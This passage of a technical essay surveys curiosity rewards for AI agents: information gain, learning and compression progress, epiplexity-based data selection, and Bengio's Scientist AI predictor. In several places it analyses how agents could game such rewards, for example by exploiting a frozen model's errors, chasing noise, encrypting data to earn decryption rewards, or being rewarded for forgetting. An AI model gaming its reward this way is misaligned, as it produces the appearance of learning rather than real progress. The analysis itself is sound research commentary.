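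The universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, but it depends on the programming language used to measure program length. This dependence hardly matters for passive prediction in the long run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. But the choice of language can matter a great deal for an agent that chooses its own data. Aslanides reports a theorem that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI on almost any given course of action forever, because AIXI never collects the data that would correct the prior.

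The information-seeking agent is better off than AIXI, because Orseau and colleagues define it for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior, and it seeks the data that AIXI never collects. But these results assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and they describe what happens eventually. In the meantime, the prior still affects which experiments look informative, and for a system with a limited budget and lifetime, that may determine most of what it ever learns.

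Information gain also counts every bit equally. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposed a different measure of exploration, partly because information gain does not account for which facts matter for the outside reward. A pure-curiosity objective has no outside reward, so any priorities among facts must come from question weights.

### Approximations with neural networks

The world model of a practical agent is a neural network with far too many possible settings for exact Bayesian updating. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated it with variational inference, which replaces the true beliefs with the closest match from a simple family. In their network, each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a width instead of a single number. Training adjusts the curves to lower

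loss = average prediction loss + KL(current curves ‖ prior curves)

and the intrinsic reward for a step is

r = KL(curves after the step ‖ curves before it)

If a curve's width stays the same, its share of the reward is the squared shift in its mean divided by twice the squared width, then by about 0.69 to convert it to bits. The same shift therefore adds more to the reward when the curve is narrow, meaning there was little uncertainty about the weight.

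The method rewards changes in the network's weights, which don't always reflect changes in knowledge. Two settings of the weights can make identical predictions, and the method would still count moving from one to the other as learning. VIME also treats the weights as independent of one another, which they aren't. These errors seem tolerable in VIME, which used the reward as a bonus to help a simulated robot find its task, but training on this reward alone would push a system to exploit them.

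The other common approximation trains several world models on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and rewards the agent for going where they disagree. A formula that Aslanides derives shows why this should work. The expected information gain equals

Σ weight of ν × KL(ν's prediction ‖ average prediction)

which is the average distance between what each hypothesis predicts and what they predict together. For the first toss of the coin, this distance is 0.208 bits for the fair hypothesis and 0.415 bits for the two-headed one, and the average is 0.311 as before. Replacing the hypotheses with a handful of trained networks gives an estimate of the gain before the agent has even acted.

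*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) used divergences of this type to plan experiments. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used a simpler measure, the variance of the networks' predictions. On the middle screen, all the networks end up predicting 50 per cent, so they agree and the reward disappears even though the prediction error remains.

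However, networks can also agree because they have the same blind spot. If every network in the ensemble has only one parameter for the right screen, they will agree there too, and the agent will ignore the pattern. Training more networks of the same kind wouldn't help. The ensemble measures disagreement among the explanations that somebody thought to include, so this is the same dependence on the hypotheses in a less visible form. (With a language model, a program can also ask for the beliefs directly before and after an experiment, as the discovery system AutoDiscovery does.)

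### A frozen learner as the world model

In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried another way to avoid the computation. Large sequence models can learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Such a model can update its predictions by reading one more observation. If it is well trained, its predictions are close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

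They first sample many environments from a chosen distribution, act randomly in each, and train a sequence model to predict what comes next. Then they freeze this model and train a policy. Each episode takes place in a newly sampled environment, and the reward comes entirely from the frozen model's predictions. The policy therefore learns how to explore new environments from the same distribution.

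The frozen model outputs predictions but no explicit beliefs about θ, so Elmoznino and colleagues needed a reward that uses predictions alone. Their main proposal scores an observation by how much it improves everything the model predicts afterwards:

r = Σ over later observations of [log₂ p(later observation | full history) − log₂ p(later observation | history without s)]

To get the probabilities without s, the program replaces s in the model's input with a blank. A random frame from the middle screen doesn't help predict anything later, so its reward is zero. This reward was compared with the surprise reward and with a form of learning progress, which measures how much better the model would predict s itself after learning from it.

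#### Why no such reward is exact in general

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals the information gain in every environment that is random and in which each state depends on the one before. Their proof uses a switch that flips each second with an unknown probability.

Suppose one agent knows that this probability is 25 per cent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 10 or 40 per cent. Both give a flip in the next second a 25 per cent chance, so both expect 0.811 bits of surprise. The first agent has nothing to learn about the switch, while the other expects to learn 0.091 bits about it from that observation. A reward computed from their identical predictions can't distinguish the two agents.

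Predictions for several seconds in a row would distinguish these two agents. But for any fixed number of seconds, another pair of starting beliefs would give the same predictions over the whole period and still differ in expected gain. This is because the predictions depend only on the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on up to some power, while the amount of noise depends on the entropy of the switch, which no finite list of such averages determines.

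They also work out what goes wrong with their own reward. Its average is

information gain + coupling − shortfall

The shortfall is the information about θ that the agent would still gain from s after all the later observations. It disappears as the episode gets longer, because the later observations then reveal θ by themselves. The coupling remains, because knowing the present state helps to predict the next one, even for an agent that already knows all the rules. With the switch that flips 25 per cent of the time, seeing its current position gives the agent 0.143 bits of information about its position a second later. An agent that understood this switch perfectly would therefore continue to receive about that much reward every second for watching it. That is less than the 0.811 bits it would get from the surprise reward, but the agent would still be rewarded without learning anything new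 about how the switch works.

In theory, scoring only predictions about the far future would fix this, because the present state no longer matters by then. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that among rewards that compare predictions with and without s, only those that push the gap between the present and the predicted future towards infinity can approach the information gain in all such environments. The model would have to predict across long stretches it hasn't seen, which current sequence models do poorly.

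#### Where it does work

The coupling vanishes if the result of an action depends only on the action and θ, not on the current state. Experimental design usually assumes this, with every trial starting afresh. The assumption holds for tests on a series of fresh samples, but not for watching the weather or for an experiment that changes the only available sample.

In this setting, the expected values are in a fixed order:

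improvement in later predictions ≤ information gain ≤ learning progress

For the first toss of the coin, the gain is 0.311 bits and the learning-progress reward is 0.364. The reward for later predictions is only 0.074 if there is one more toss, because a single toss carries so little information about the coin that knowing the first barely improves the prediction of the second. With ten more tosses, it is 0.309. This reward approaches the true gain as the number of later tosses grows, even early in an episode, whereas learning progress approaches it only after many tosses, when there is little left to gain.

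Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three such environments:

- **An unknown function.** The policy measures a smooth random surface at 26 points. The area is a checkerboard of 64 tiles, half of them almost free of noise and half with a noise variance of 5, against a variance of 1 for the surface itself. An exact Bayesian reasoner then uses the measurements to predict the surface elsewhere, and the score is how well it does.
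- **Mastermind.** The policy has 8 guesses to find a code of 7 pegs in 6 colours. There are 279,936 possible codes, so it has about 18 bits to learn. In the noisy version, one colour is corrupt: the game secretly replaces it in each guess with a random colour before giving feedback.
- **Alchemy.** The policy combines 108 types of stone with 6 potions to discover the rules of a made-up chemistry, with 5 trials. In the noisy version, one type of stone gives random results.

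The policies ranked as follows:

| Environment | Surprise | Later predictions | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown function, noisy | Worse than random | As good as training on the score | As good as training on the score |
| Mastermind | Near-optimal | About the same | About the same |
| Mastermind, noisy | Worse than random | Good | Good |
| Alchemy | Strong | Strong | Somewhat behind |
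| Alchemy, noisy | Worse than random | Best | Behind later predictions |

On the unknown function, the surprise policy's score fell steadily during training while its reward rose. Without noise, the surprise policy did very well, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that a trained network can substitute for exact Bayesian reasoning, at least in small worlds. But some of the tests are easier than they look. The checkerboard was the same in every episode, so the policy could memorise where the noise was. In the noisy games, exact reasoning took too much compute, so the frozen model that supplied the reward also supplied the final score. If the policy had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, that score might not have revealed it.

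Mistakes of that kind are likely to be more common in larger worlds. The frozen model learned from random actions, but a curious policy soon stops acting randomly and reaches situations the model has rarely seen. The model's errors cancel out of the reward for later predictions only if they are the same with and without s, whereas the surprise reward includes even those errors in full. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training the model and the policy together, but note that this could make training unstable because the reward would keep changing. They also mention using large pretrained models, which are often poorly calibrated as Bayesian predictors.

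The method also needs a distribution of environments to train on, and this distribution is the prior. For Mastermind, a program can generate any number of secret codes. But nobody can sample universes with different laws of physics from the distribution that ours came from, so using the method for fundamental science would require writing a simulator of possible worlds. The agent could then be curious only about how those simulated worlds differ.

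## Learning progress and compression progress as the reward

To compute its information gain, an agent needs explicit beliefs about how its world works. Learning progress needs only a world model and its loss. The training program measures the loss on some data, lets the model learn, and measures the loss on the same data again. The reward is the fall in the loss:

r = log₂ p_new(data) − log₂ p_old(data)

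where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives to the data before and after the update. If an update raises the probability of a frame from 50 to 90 per cent, the reward is 0.85 bits.

Rewarding error assumes that the model will improve wherever its error is large. Schmidhuber (2008) calls this assumption optimistic in *Driven by Compression Progress*. His 1991 system instead rewarded expected improvement, using an extra network that learned to predict how much the world model would change. Noise pushes the model's parameters back and forth without moving them far in the long run, so the extra network could learn to expect little lasting change from noise.

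The formula doesn't specify which data to test on, and testing on the frame the agent has just seen can reward it for noise. Suppose a gradient learner watches the coin-flip screen, and a white frame moves its probability of white from 50 to 55 per cent. The agent earns 0.14 bits despite learning nothing about the coin. The next black frame pushes the probability back and earns a similar amount. Elmoznino and colleagues' claim that learning progress gives no reward for pure noise is true of a learner that already knows the coin is fair, but a learner that keeps adjusting to the latest flip would go on earning. A learner that memorises could store every flip and earn a full bit each time. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) similarly objects that comparing the error just before and just after a single experience works only for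 slow learners, and that random fluctuations can distort the comparison.

Schmidhuber's rule tests the old and new models on the whole history so far. If the agent has seen 500 white and 500 black frames, raising the predicted probability of white from 50 to 55 per cent increases the total loss by about 7 bits, so the update no longer counts as progress. The rule also penalises forgetting. But it doesn't detect a model that only memorises, because that model's loss on its own history is zero.

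### Counting the size of the model

Compression progress deals with the memoriser by charging for the model as well:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

r = old description length − new description length

The number of bits needed to encode the data is the model's total loss, because a model that gives an event probability p can be turned into a code that uses about −log₂ p bits for it. Memorising a coin flip shortens the encoded data by 1 bit but adds at least 1 bit to the model, so it saves no bits overall.

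Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 frames from the alternating screen as 1,000 bits, without noticing that they alternate. Then it finds the program "write white, black 500 times". In a suitable language, this program takes 40 bits: 2 for the pair, 9 for the number 500 and 29 for the instruction to repeat. The agent's reward is the 960 bits it saved. After that, it earns nothing for watching the screen, because the program already predicts every frame.

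A thousand coin flips never produce a reward. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences but fewer than 2⁹⁶⁰ programs shorter than 960 bits, so the chance that some program shortens the sequence by more than 40 bits is below one in a trillion. A dark room produces no reward either, because its description is already about as short as it can be. Schmidhuber uses darkness and white noise as examples of boring data.

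Schmidhuber describes progress in physics as compression. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the description of many falling objects, and Einstein's general relativity shortens it further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. He calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. He also concentrates on the case where the outside reward is always zero, so his is one of the few detailed proposals for a pure-curiosity objective.

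However, the size of the reward depends on when the agent makes the discovery. An agent that notices the alternation after 100 frames saves about 63 bits, and one that notices after a million frames saves about 999,950, although both have learned the same thing. The reward therefore favours piling up unexplained data before explaining them. (In the extreme, a system could encrypt data itself and earn a reward for decrypting them.)

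It is also unclear how to count the bits in a neural network. Storing every parameter of a large model exactly would take billions of bits, most of which have little to do with what the model has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point to an approximation that adds up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. This sum works as a code length because a sender and a receiver can start with identical untrained networks and train them on the same examples as they go, without sending the parameters. A network can't shorten the code by memorising coin flips, because each flip has already added a bit of loss before the network learns from it. Epiplexity, a recent measure of the structure that a learner with limited compute can find in data, builds on the same kind of two-part description.

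### Where the three measures disagree

Information gain measures a change in beliefs, learning progress a fall in some loss, and compression progress a fall in the length of a description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the three overlap a good deal but that none of them includes the others. These cases separate them:

| What happens | Information gain | Learning progress | Compression progress |
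|---|---|---|---|
| A single frame shows whether the particle exists | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A learner memorises 1,000 flips of a coin it knows to be fair | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A learner finds a 500-bit program for 1,000 stored digits of π | 0 | 3,322 | 2,822 |

Schmidhuber uses the example of the digits of π, which look random. No simple statistical learner predicts the next digit better than chance, but a short program computes them all. In the table, the agent finds this program by thinking about digits it already has. Its information gain is zero because it has made no new observations, and the measure assumes an ideal reasoner that would have immediately worked out all the consequences of the old ones.

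Much of theoretical science resembles the π case. General relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Compression progress would reward that explanation, while information gain wouldn't. I think this is a strong reason to prefer compression progress for a system that is supposed to understand the universe.

Rewarding compression progress can undervalue isolated facts. Recording whether a particular particle exists takes 1 bit, the same length as the fact itself, so the agent earns a reward only if the answer also helps shorten the description of something else.

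### Estimating progress in practice

Retesting a model on its whole history after every update is far too slow for a robot, so Oudeyer and colleagues compared recent errors with slightly older ones. If the comparison pooled errors from all activities, the robot's error would drop whenever it switched from something hard, such as gripping objects, to something easy, and it would earn a reward for switching back and forth.

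Their robot therefore divides its experience into regions and tracks progress in each one. It starts with a single region. When a region contains too many examples, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. To measure progress, the program averages roughly the last 25 errors and subtracts the result from the same average 15 examples earlier. The robot usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress lately, and sometimes acts at random.

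One experiment rewarded a simulated robot for learning progress. The robot had two wheels and a loudspeaker, and it had to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sound. Some frequencies made the toy move at random. Others made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero, and the rest made it stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it. Once it could predict the distance well in that case, it moved on to the sounds that made the toy stand still. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move at random.

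The random explorer was faster at first because it spent a third of its time on the stationary toy while the curious robot worked on the easy case. The curious robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot finished learning about the stationary toy around 2.6 times sooner than the random explorer.

More recent methods train a network to estimate progress. The learning-progress method of Hou and colleagues, which held up well against a noisy TV, has an error model that learns how wrong the previous version of the world model was in each situation. The reward is

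r = error expected from the previous version − error of the current version

On a coin flip, both errors are the same on average, so the reward averages zero. The program doesn't have to keep the old world model or run it again.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a 248-million-parameter language model that learned to carry out instructions in a text world called Little-Zoo. The model had 25,000 goals, such as picking up an object or growing a plant, and 80 per cent were impossible because something necessary was missing. Only 0.1 per cent involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. Testing every goal once per 1,000 episodes would have added 12.5 million episodes to a training run of 500,000.

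MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success at any goal. Progress on a goal is the difference between the current estimate and an older one. Because the estimator takes the goal as text, success at growing one plant also raises its estimate for similar plants. On goals the agent had never practised, its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. Among methods that did not use expert groupings of the goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90 per cent success in every category. A method with such groupings learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group.

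In MAGELLAN, learning progress only determines which goal the agent practises, and the reward is still success at that goal. Gaven and colleagues also count a decline in ability as progress, so that the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. This is sensible for choosing what to practise, but if progress measured this way were the reward, the agent would be rewarded for forgetting.

### The costs, and a way around some of them

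All these estimates are substitutes for a measurement that takes a lot of compute. Finding out exactly how much each of 1,000 possible experiments would teach a model would require training 1,000 copies of it. Elmoznino and colleagues consider such inner rounds of training impractical at scale.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe why it is also hard to train a network to predict progress. Each label may require a full round of training. Labels also go out of date, because a text that improved the model a lot earlier in training may no longer improve it. And models learn from large batches, so it is hard to tell which items caused an improvement. For example, a grammar and a novel in the same language may each help little unless both are in the batch. Schmidhuber's own design adds a delay, since the program that looks for better compression runs in the background and may find it long after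 the action that made it possible.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, avoids some of this by replacing the amount of progress with a yes-or-no test. The system searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, and accepts the first pair it finds for which

- the old solver can't do the task,
- the changed solver can, and
- the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

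Then it starts again. The search tries pairs that are quick to describe and check before more complicated ones. A task can also be to do something the system can already do, but with less time or memory, so the system sometimes simplifies what it knows instead of adding to it. Checking for forgetting could become very slow as the number of tasks grows, so the system can record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that a change affects.

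Something can be new without being worth knowing. A solver could pass the test every time by adding one more arbitrary answer to a table. Schmidhuber replies that storage eventually runs out, which forces the solver to find rules that cover many tasks, and that reusing old code is often easier. That is plausible for a small network, but a computer with a lot of memory could store arbitrary answers for a very long time. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that the search is greedy, and that a supply of easy tasks can keep it from reaching hard ones, at least temporarily.

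### Judging interest before the effort

Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that information gain, learning progress and compression progress measure what a learner gained from material only after studying it, but a learner with more material than it can ever study has to choose beforehand. They therefore define interestingness as the compression progress the learner can expect from further effort.

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) argue that recent progress on a task doesn't capture much of what makes the task worth practising, such as what it will help the agent learn later. To judge which tasks were worth practising, they combined measured progress with a language model's estimates of these later benefits and of whether practising a task now would work at all. On 256 goals in the game Craftax, the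 improvement ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the learner transferred skills between tasks.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that using a language model to identify what is interesting goes far enough. The model has learned what interests humans, but a machine may learn most from something else, and the model may not identify dead ends in fields that no human has explored. Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead look for a signal in the learner's own record.

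#### Complexity-runtime profiles

The length of the shortest program that produces a string of data depends on how many steps the program is allowed to run. With very few steps, the program has to contain the whole string and print it. With slightly more, a loop can produce the alternating string, and the shortest length drops from about 1,000 bits to 40. The digits of π take more steps to compute, so their drop comes at a higher step limit. A string's complexity-runtime profile is the graph of this shortest length against the step limit, and each drop is called a breakthrough.

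Herrmann and Schmidhuber judge a new object in context by attaching it to the learner's compressed history and considering the profile of the two together. A drop in that profile can then come from a pattern within the object or from a connection with something the learner already knows.

The proofs use a related profile that has model size on the horizontal axis instead of time. Suppose the best description of a string found so far takes 700 bits, 100 for the model and 600 for noise that the model doesn't explain. If the learner has since checked all models of up to 120 bits without finding a shorter description, the stagnation length is 20 bits (120 − 100).

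The chance of another breakthrough follows from counting strings. If there is nothing more to find, the 600 noise bits can take any values, so there are roughly 2⁶⁰⁰ such strings. If a model of 120 bits or more gives a shorter description, fewer than 580 bits are left for noise, so there are only about 2⁵⁸⁰ of those. When all strings of the same length are equally likely, the chance of a further breakthrough is therefore about

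2⁵⁸⁰ / 2⁶⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰

or one in a million. Every further bit without success halves it, and the expected progress shrinks at the same rate. The estimate leaves out factors that can be as large as a power of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 bits, a factor of 1,000 already amounts to 10 bits, so short gaps prove little.

This exponential fall is in bits of model size, not time. To convert bits to runtime, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function, the largest number of steps a program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a problem's prospects halve with every year without a result.

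#### The role of the prior

The counting argument assumed that all strings of the same length are equally likely, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the Length Prior. The Algorithmic Prior, the one in Solomonoff induction, favours strings that short programs produce. The Speed Prior also penalises programs that take a long time. For the same 700-bit description, their approximate formulas give:

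| Prior | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About one in a million | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 579 times higher | 290 bits |
| Speed | Practically zero | 290 bits |

Overall, the learner with the Algorithmic Prior expects about 84,000 times as much progress as the one with the Length Prior, from the same record. A learner with the Speed Prior expects so little progress because it assumes it would already have found any description that is quick to run. How long a curious system should persist with a problem therefore depends heavily on how lawful it assumes the world is, which is one of the things it is trying to find out.

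In this theory, the time since the last breakthrough matters, while the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Oudeyer's robots and MAGELLAN are instead guided by the size of recent progress.

#### Tests on three computing systems

Because Busy Beaver runtimes are physically impossible, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length on three simple systems, each of which can in principle compute anything a normal computer can:

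- **2-tag systems**, which repeatedly remove two symbols from the front of a string and add others to the end: about 120 million programs.
- **Rule 110**, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours: about 34 million programs.
- **Brainfuck**, a programming language with very few instructions: about 2.3 billion programs.

They stopped programs that hadn't finished after 100,000 steps. For each output that several programs produced, they tracked how the shortest program changed as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the more steps had passed since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The Algorithmic Prior predicted more remaining progress than the Length Prior. The Speed Prior did better than in the theory, especially on Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

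These tests support the trend at runtimes computers can reach, but the programs were tiny, with at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck and 25 bits in Rule 110. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the same pattern when neural networks train or reason for longer, but they haven't tested this.

They also suspect that the theory gives too little weight to past discoveries for parts of the real world. Living things, the weather and the Mandelbrot set seem to offer new regularities at every level of detail, so a long history of discoveries should suggest that more will follow, even after a pause. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours such objects. Physics may well be such an object, and a system that used only the time since the last breakthrough would tend to abandon its oldest open problems first.

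## What the training data would be

Curiosity rewards score an agent's choices, such as which screen to watch or which experiment to run. A fixed data set in a fixed order gives the agent nothing to choose. If the agent in the room with the screens learned from a recording instead, its world model could still learn the eight-frame pattern. But its policy would learn nothing, because the policy's update compares the rewards of different choices, and a recording allows only one course of events.

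A log of another agent's choices is a little better because it contains actions. But it doesn't show which frames the agent would have seen if it had chosen differently, and the agent's rewards depended on what it knew at the time.

### One training record

A curious system therefore has to collect data while it learns. Suppose it is studying a family of chemical compounds and gives a 20 per cent probability to the hypothesis that they all dissolve in water. If the hypothesis is false, it expects any one of them to dissolve with a probability of 12.5 per cent. It tests one compound, which dissolves. The training record would look like this:

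| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| History | All earlier tests and their results |
| Action | Put compound 7 in water |
| Prediction before | 30% that it dissolves, 20% that the whole family does |
| Observation | It dissolves |
| Prediction after | 67% that the whole family dissolves |
| Reward | 0.74 bits of information gain |

If the reward is learning progress instead, the two predictions cover a body of test data.

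Any learner that ran these tests would have the same history, action and observation, but the predictions and the reward depend on what the learner knows at the time. A learner that already knew the answer would have received no reward from the same test. So nobody can write the rewards into a data set in advance, and a stored reward soon goes out of date. Old observations remain useful for training the world model, but a program that reuses them to train the policy has to recompute the rewards.

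### Text chosen for how much it teaches

The easiest training data to obtain is a fixed library of texts. The system can choose which text to read next, and its reward is how much the reading improves its world model. It can't try out every text before choosing, so it has to predict how much each one would help.

Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed one in 2022. They scored each training example by its reducible loss:

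score = current model's loss − loss of a reference model trained on separate data

The score subtracts the reference model's loss, as an estimate of the noise, from the current model's loss. Random characters score close to zero because both models predict them badly, and text that the current model has mastered also scores low. But anything too hard for the reference model looks like noise, and Bhaskara and Wang's critic, which makes a similar subtraction, has a similar weakness. Somebody also has to choose the separate data used to train the reference model. That choice determines what the reference model is good at, so it implicitly gives some questions more weight than others.

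#### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a measure of how much structure a body of data contains for a learner with limited compute. Epiplexity is the size of the model that best compresses the data within a given compute budget. The best model is the one that minimises the expected length of the whole description, which includes the model itself. The rest of the description is what remains random for a learner with that budget. A file of random passwords has almost no epiplexity because no model helps to predict it, and a line repeated a million times has very little because a tiny model is enough.

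Because the budget is part of the definition, the output of a good cipher counts as noise for a learner that can't break it. The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues point out that language models learn English better from left to right than from right to left, although the information content is the same in both directions under classical information theory.

No program can search through all possible models, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run. They start from the code length that Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point to, the sum of the losses on new text as the network learns from it. That sum covers the text and the finished network together, so subtracting what the same text would cost with the finished network leaves the cost of the network:

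epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss when the token first appeared − finished network's loss on that token)

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The following made-up losses, in bits per token, show how the estimate treats three texts of 4 million tokens:

| Text | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passwords | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
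| One line repeated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 million bits |
| Textbook | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 million bits |

The textbook scores far higher, even though the network ends up predicting it much less accurately than the repeated line. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual preference for simplicity. The learner should look for the smallest model of any given data, but perhaps it should choose data for which even that model is large.

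The estimate assumes the network hasn't seen the text before. If it trains on the same text repeatedly, it can lower its loss by memorising, and memorised passwords would then count as structure. Finzi and colleagues also say epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. The invented history of a fantasy kingdom, for example, could score as high as a chemistry textbook.

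#### What happened when researchers maximised it

In August 2026, Su and colleagues used epiplexity as a training signal. They first trained a separate small language model on each of the five largest sources in the Pile, a collection of training text. Models trained on sources with higher epiplexity tended to do better on seven general tests, with a correlation of 0.88. This is encouraging, but five sources is a very small sample.

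Their selection method, EpiSelect, fits a curve to the loss on each source during training and extrapolates it. If the sources don't affect one another, the formula for the expected gain from reading more of a source reduces to

gain = α × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

where α measures how quickly the loss falls as the model reads more. A source of pure noise is already at its lowest possible loss, so its gain is zero, as is the gain from a source the model has mastered. The full version also estimates how much reading one source helps with another. Most of these effects turned out to be small, though a few were strong, and some worked in only one direction.

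The program then converts the gains into proportions for the next batch of text. The conversion is gentle. With the setting that Su and colleagues used, a source with a gain of 0.3 would get 57 per cent of the batch and a source of pure noise would get the other 43 per cent, if these were the only two. This may be one reason why the improvements are modest. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests after training on 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text:

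| Model size | No selection | ADO, the best earlier method | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

Su and colleagues had started with the Pile but abandoned it. A model trained only on its largest source, ordinary web pages, did better than one trained with ADO on the whole collection. The gains that earlier work credited to clever text selection may therefore come largely from how much web text each method picked.

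They also had one language model write training text for another. Both started as copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The writer's reward was the fall in the learner's loss on everything the writer had produced so far, which is close to Schmidhuber's rule of testing on the whole history. For comparison, they rewarded one writer for text that a model finds easy to predict, and another for the fall in the learner's loss on the latest batch alone.

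| What the writer was paid for | Perplexity of its text | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Easy text | 6 | 46.8% |
| The latest batch only | 170 | 0.2% |
| Progress on everything written so far | 58 | 0.7% |
| (Real web text) | 25 | 3.4% |

Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely next tokens, so a loss of 5 bits is a perplexity of 32. The writer rewarded for easy text repeated itself, and the one whose reward was based on the latest batch drifted towards noise. The history-based reward avoided both problems, which is good evidence that the choice of test data matters as much in practice as in theory.

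The benefit to the learner is less clear. After additional training on a set of language tasks, learners trained on the history-based writer's text averaged 76.7 points, compared with 73.9 for plain GPT-2. But learners trained on text from an untrained copy of the writer averaged 76.0, and the 0.7-point gap is small compared with the variation between runs. All of the learners also became worse at predicting real text. When both models started from random weights, the method brought essentially no improvement.

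### Text corrected or labelled for truth

None of these scores measures whether a text is true. A consistent false theory can be very learnable, and a model that predicts text about it well will have a low loss on that text. Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have proposed opposite solutions.

On June 20, 2025, Musk announced that the next version of Grok would rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that the rewriting was meant to add missing information and delete errors. Musk also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant politically incorrect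 but true statements.

A model that carefully rewrites its training data could improve it by detecting contradictions between sources, working out a missing step in a proof or correcting a date that a hundred other documents give differently. Finzi and colleagues' work supports the idea that computation alone can make data more useful to a limited learner. But the rewriting model has no new observations, so it can't correct an error that it shares with its sources. It may also wrongly classify a true statement as false and change it. The retrained model would then be trained on the same mistake throughout its data, and its low loss would show only that its predictions match its predecessor's output. Asking people on X for divisive facts adds another bias, because those who reply aren't a random sample of people who know something.

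On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel asked Musk how he would keep Grok truth-seeking, and Musk talked mostly about reasoning. He said the axioms should be as close to true as possible and shouldn't contradict one another, and that conclusions should follow from them with the right probability. Such checks can expose inconsistencies, but consistent beliefs can still be false.

#### Scientist AI

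Bengio's plan is to keep the false statements and record who made them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, whose central component is a predictor that gives the probability that a statement is true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a source made a claim at a particular time. The paper's example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that the society made this claim is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating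 upward. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in this second category.

The predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. Whenever a record states that somebody claimed x, the training process must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability. Suppose ten websites make the same claim, and each would be three times as likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. If the claim started at even odds and they checked it independently, the odds rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, about 59,000 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds rise only to 3 to 1. Information about sources and dates helps the predictor tell these cases apart, whereas a model that only imitates text mainly learns that the claim is common on websites.

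The objective is a loss that is zero only when, for every question,

predictor's answer = probability given the prior and the whole data set

The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the factual form lets users ask this predictor about the world itself, whereas users can only ask ordinary language models what a person would say.

This would be a truth-seeking objective without curiosity. The data set stays fixed during training, and the training process never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers. New observations can enter only through a later training run. Bengio and colleagues want this separation because they think rewarding a system for the effects of its outputs gives it hidden goals. A separate program could use the predictor's probabilities to calculate which experiment has the highest expected information gain. That would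 add a policy to the world model, and the policy's choices would need their own safety arguments.

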